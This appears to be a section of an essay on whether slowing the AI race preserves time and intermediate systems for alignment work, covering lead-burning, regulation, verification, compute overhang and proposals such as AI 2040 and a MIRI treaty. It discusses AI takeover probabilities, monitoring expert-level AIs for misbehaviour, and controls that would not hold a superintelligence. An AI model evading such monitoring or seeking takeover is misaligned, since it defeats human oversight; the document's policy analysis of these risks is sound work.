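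The order in which things speed up could also help distinguish the two causes. A company that is only racing may cut its safety tests while training takes as long as before. If the loop is responsible, new systems should first start arriving more often, and researchers would run out of time even if nobody had decided to shorten a test. Tracking the gap between the two leading companies in both points and months would show whether a lead still gives as much time for practice as it used to.

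These observations wouldn't show how much of the loop a company would run without rivals. The best evidence might be how long the company waits between finishing a model and letting that model work on the next one. If the wait gets shorter whenever a competitor comes close, racing is driving the loop. Companies could check this in their own records, but outsiders usually learn only when a model was released, not when it started work inside the company.

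## What slowing the race would restore

The argument that slowing the race would help with only one of the two causes assumes that capability levels go by too quickly either because developers race or because the feedback loop speeds up research. It also assumes that slowing the race removes only the racing. If both assumptions are true, slowing the race would not restore the levels lost to the feedback loop.

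Racing and the loop are probably the main causes of lost levels, though not the only ones, so the argument depends mostly on whether slowing the race leaves the loop unchanged. That varies with how the race is slowed. The leading developer could pause and use up its lead, rivals could agree to slow down, or a government could limit the speed of automated research.

### Three measures and a lone developer

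The table applies each measure to the invented 14-point band from the earlier comparison, which takes 12 months to cross without racing or fast takeoff. It assumes the leader is four months ahead.

| | Leader with close rivals | Lone developer |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Developer pauses without falling behind | Up to 6.7 months | As long as it likes |
| Rivals stop competing | 4 months | 4 months |
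| A rule limits progress to 14 points a year | 12 months | 12 months |

A pause by the leader also slows the loop, but only if the company stops its AI researchers as well as its training. OpenAI let other research continue during its July pause. If AI agents keep finding better algorithms while training is on hold, the next system may be a bigger step up than it would have been without the pause.

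An agreement to stop competing has the weakest direct effect, because every company could run the loop as before. It would let a company pause to study its systems without being overtaken, but it wouldn't require a pause.

A limit on automated research works whether a company is hurrying because of rivals, profit or curiosity. It is the only one of the three measures that would constrain a lone developer, who could pause for years without falling behind a rival but might not want to. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company could then become a lone developer, and its AI could still cross the band in four months.

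So the argument holds for an agreement that ends competition and limits nothing else, but not for the other two measures. It also leaves out how much those two depend on the race. Rivals determine how long a leader can pause, and a government will hesitate to limit research at home while foreign companies continue theirs. Someone who thinks the loop is the main reason there are few weaker systems to learn from may still need to slow the race first.

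### What one company can do alone

Carlsmith uses the term "individual capability restraint" for slowing down without anybody else's cooperation. A company can "burn a lead" by using it for safety work, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It might drop out because it won't risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, or because it wants to reduce the pressure on others.

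A company that drops out of the race can put more of its staff and chips into safety research and publish the results. This increases the alignment work done each month but adds few months in which to do it, because the other companies keep racing. Its researchers would also be studying older systems than the ones that matter most, unless a rival gave them access to newer ones.

Greenblatt estimates how much time different levels of support for safety would provide. In his Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI. In Plan D, a small team inside the company has limited compute for reducing risk and almost no extra time. It tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover. In Plan E, hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

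Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, which relies on strong international cooperation. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show the value of extra months alone, because a world willing to wait ten years would also spend much more on safety. Despite the lower risk under Plan A, he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

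### What one government can require

In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, because governments already have the means to regulate companies. He thinks a company whose work might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that proceeding should be illegal until a neutral third party has certified the case.

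Kokotajlo has also moved towards favouring domestic rules first. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before a deal with China, since domestic rules are probably easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also told the 80,000 Hours podcast that much of China's progress builds on America's (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, and America would lose less of its lead than the length of the slowdown suggests.

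AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* that month. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the group's work, lists the options the group proposed, including letting companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

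This rule would directly lengthen the loop's generation time. Suppose an improvement normally takes three months to start helping with research, and the rule raises that to 12. With returns to research of 1.5, software that had already doubled 40 times would take about a year to reach 60 doublings, instead of three months. Researchers would also have nine months to study each model before it helped to build another. But a stronger model might exist before those nine months were over, because older models could keep building successors.

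Another option is to limit the share of compute that goes to research. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September that leading developers spend about half of their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, a fivefold cut would make progress about 2.2 times slower, and the four-month band would last nearly nine months. The effect would fade as companies added compute. A company that tripled its total compute every year would regain its original research compute in about 18 months.

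Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular automated research jobs in data centres. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at once, they would not begin until mid-2028, about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research.

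It would be hard to check whether a company had obeyed a limit on capability growth. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a company could gain 3.5 points each quarter. But Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro's score is about seven points wide, which is half a year of progress at that rate. A regulator relying on the index might be unable to tell whether a company had obeyed the limit or made two quarters' progress in one. Limits on training compute are easier to check, but they miss gains from better algorithms.

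### Holding AI near the level of human experts

The most detailed proposal for a long slowdown is AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's team put the chance of something like it at 5–20%.

By Hamamoto's account, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and pause all new training runs while they install devices to check that nobody is cheating. Research resumes in 2030. Astral Codex Ten explains that both governments then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, and companies may train any system below it. The governments stop raising the ceiling in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and start moving carefully towards superintelligence in 2040.

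This plan, also called Plan A like Greenblatt's, would restore both time and systems to learn from. Companies would publish their research, so dozens of them in many countries would catch up with the frontier. Researchers could then compare many separately trained systems at about the same level. During the pause, large numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other AIs watched for misbehaviour. Researchers would also deliberately train some misaligned models to study how they behave.

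The five-year pause would come at a good point, because expert-level systems would resemble the dangerous ones more closely than anything available today. But researchers would have no systems above that level to study during the pause. The Astral Codex Ten essay accepts that the controls would not hold a true superintelligence. If the decisive failures appear only above expert level, researchers would have five years to prepare for them but could not observe any in that time.

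Kokotajlo expects alignment to take much more than a few months. He told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably have to stop several times and restart some training with a different design. He doubted that people could finish in a decade without AI help, but thought a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. His plan allows the pause to continue if a few years isn't enough. Even if governments adopt the plan, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

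Hamamoto also reports rough estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, for several ways the United States might respond. In these estimates, takeoff is the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

| Response | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Verified deal with China | About 6 years | 72% |
| Sabotage of China's AI projects | About 2–3 years | 50% |
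| Domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| Leading company burns its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% |

Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise figures, but he estimates that a leader that uses up some of its lead lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks compared with racing, yet raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Sabotage adds six to 18 months compared with domestic regulation and raises the chance by five points. Lifland must therefore think that what developers do with the time matters a great deal, as well as how much of it they have.

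Researchers at MIRI would stop much earlier. Under their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while people kept using current AI. Governments would limit the computation used in training and track AI chips to enforce the limits. MIRI says the halt would have to last until development could proceed safely, which might take decades.

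The MIRI halt would give researchers almost unlimited time with systems like today's, but no time with systems closer to the dangerous level. That makes sense if, like Yudkowsky and Soares, you expect little from practice and hope for better theory. But if you think the most useful lessons come from systems just below the dangerous level, stopping so early gives up much of what researchers could learn with the extra time.

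The Astral Codex Ten essay argues against a decades-long wait, mainly because agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted several decades but had lapsed by 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

### Who can see automated research

These agreements need a way to detect cheating. Chips are the easiest part to check because few factories can make them and most end up in large data centres. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They expect verification hardware to cost a few billion dollars at first, then to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

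Inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are used for, because a chip does much the same work whether it runs a model for customers or runs the same model as an AI researcher. The AI researcher's experiments are easier to detect, since many of them involve training. Inspectors could therefore enforce a complete stop to training more easily than a limit on its speed. Once some training is allowed again, someone has to examine the research itself.

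Companies use their strongest AI systems internally first, and outsiders currently see little of that use. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anybody outside knowing. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power stations.

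*AI 2040* goes much further. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. *total research transparency would be nice* describes a proposal under which outsiders could see roughly what a company's own researchers see, such as training code and model designs, and run roughly the same experiments, including training the models further. This would restore almost all of the lost outside access, and university researchers could practise on frontier systems at the same time as the developers.

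Governments that can see dangerous research still have to decide what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for lacking a procedure for deciding what to ban. It quotes a passage set in 2031, when a Chinese company gets early results in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while people use it. American officials want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, so the two countries' leaders bargain and threaten until China agrees.

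The example matters in practice because the scenario's safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, and a model that gains abilities afterwards is no longer the one researchers tested. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, but that openness followed by bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That is fair if the alternative is no agreement. But if leaders took six months to agree on a ban and the loop crossed the band in four, the system under discussion would be outdated before they agreed.

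### Whether algorithms can be slowed as chips can

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on chips. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, it would take about 400 chips in five years, and if software becomes ten times as efficient every year, it would take 100 in three years. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, once academic hardware is enough to train such a system, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

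Limits on chips could also slow algorithmic progress, but how much is unsettled, because it depends on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they don't, limiting large training runs would slow the search for better algorithms. If they do, a large AI workforce could keep finding better algorithms within any limit on the size of training runs.

MIRI's *Summary* explains that the treaty would restrict research in certain sensitive areas because advances in algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a lethal AI. This restriction addresses the problem directly but is hard to enforce, since people can develop ideas without a factory or anything else that satellites could detect.

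In *AI 2040*, governments steer companies towards progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Hamamoto's reason is that people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The plan's openness adds to the risk, because a secret project could use every published method. *AI 2040* still estimates that a country hiding about 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that estimate is too optimistic, the agreement might have to end before researchers had finished learning from the expert-level systems.

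### When slowing down loses levels

The strongest objection to a slowdown is that it could leave researchers with fewer intermediate systems than they would have had otherwise. If factories keep making chips while companies train no larger models, a large stock of unused chips could build up by the time the slowdown ends.

Ten times as much training compute raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 15 points. If the stock of chips grew tenfold during a pause, a company could therefore cross the whole 14-point band in a single training run, without any new algorithm, leaving no systems in between for anyone to learn from.

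Extra chips would also speed up the loop. Kokotajlo expects that if an agreement collapsed, developers might have ten or even 100 times as much compute as when it began. He guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast, so 100 times as much would make it about nine times as fast. At that speed, a band that would have taken four months before the agreement would take about two weeks.

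This is also an argument for starting soon, as in OpenAI's strategy of moving gradually through the levels. While chips are scarce, a company has to wait for new data centres before it can reach the next level, which gives people time to study its existing systems. If everybody waited until chips were plentiful, the same systems would arrive later and closer together.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If a company's compute triples every year, a four-month pause increases it by about 44%, which is worth about 2.4 points. A three-year pause multiplies it by 27, which is worth more than 21 points. A leader that uses a short lead to slow down therefore risks little from overhang, but a long international pause could build up more than enough overhang to skip the band.

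But a company with spare chips doesn't have to use them all at once. It could train a model with twice as much compute as its last one, study it, and then double again. Developers who agreed to end a slowdown could plan to scale up this way. If the agreement to slow down collapsed instead, each would fear that a rival was about to use all of its chips at once. So overhang is most dangerous when racing resumes, which makes it a stronger argument against a fragile agreement than against a durable one.

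*AI 2040* tries to limit the damage from a collapse of the deal by making progress reversible. Kokotajlo wants countries to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built since the deal, returning them to roughly where they started. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each can threaten the other's. According to the critique of the deal, this may not be stable. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to judge whether a dangerous takeoff had begun, and they might disagree. A country less dependent on AI might also destroy the data centres to weaken its rival.

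MIRI's proposal would avoid some of the overhang by restricting research as well as training. Fewer ideas would have accumulated by the time the halt ended, and developers would have no fixed end date to race from. But if a halt that early collapsed, researchers would have learned nothing from systems more capable than today's. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* favors its own plan over an indefinite shutdown for a similar reason, while allowing that a shutdown might be better if it lasted.

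Slowing the race can mean exchanging one kind of practice for another. Suppose an agreement holds AI just below the band for three years and then collapses, and AI then crosses the band in two weeks instead of four months. Researchers gain three years with slightly weaker systems but lose three and a half months with the most relevant ones. The exchange is worthwhile if most lessons carry over from just below the band, but not if the informative failures appear only inside it.

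How companies behave after a delay could provide evidence about overhang. If a model trained after a pause scores as high as the earlier trend predicted, the company has made up the lost time with a larger step. If its score lags the trend by the length of the pause, the delay has lasted. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short for this test because it corresponds to only about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a single score. A better test is possible when a developer suddenly gets several times as many chips, perhaps because a large data centre opens. Its training records would show whether it built and studied models of intermediate size or went straight to the largest its chips allowed.
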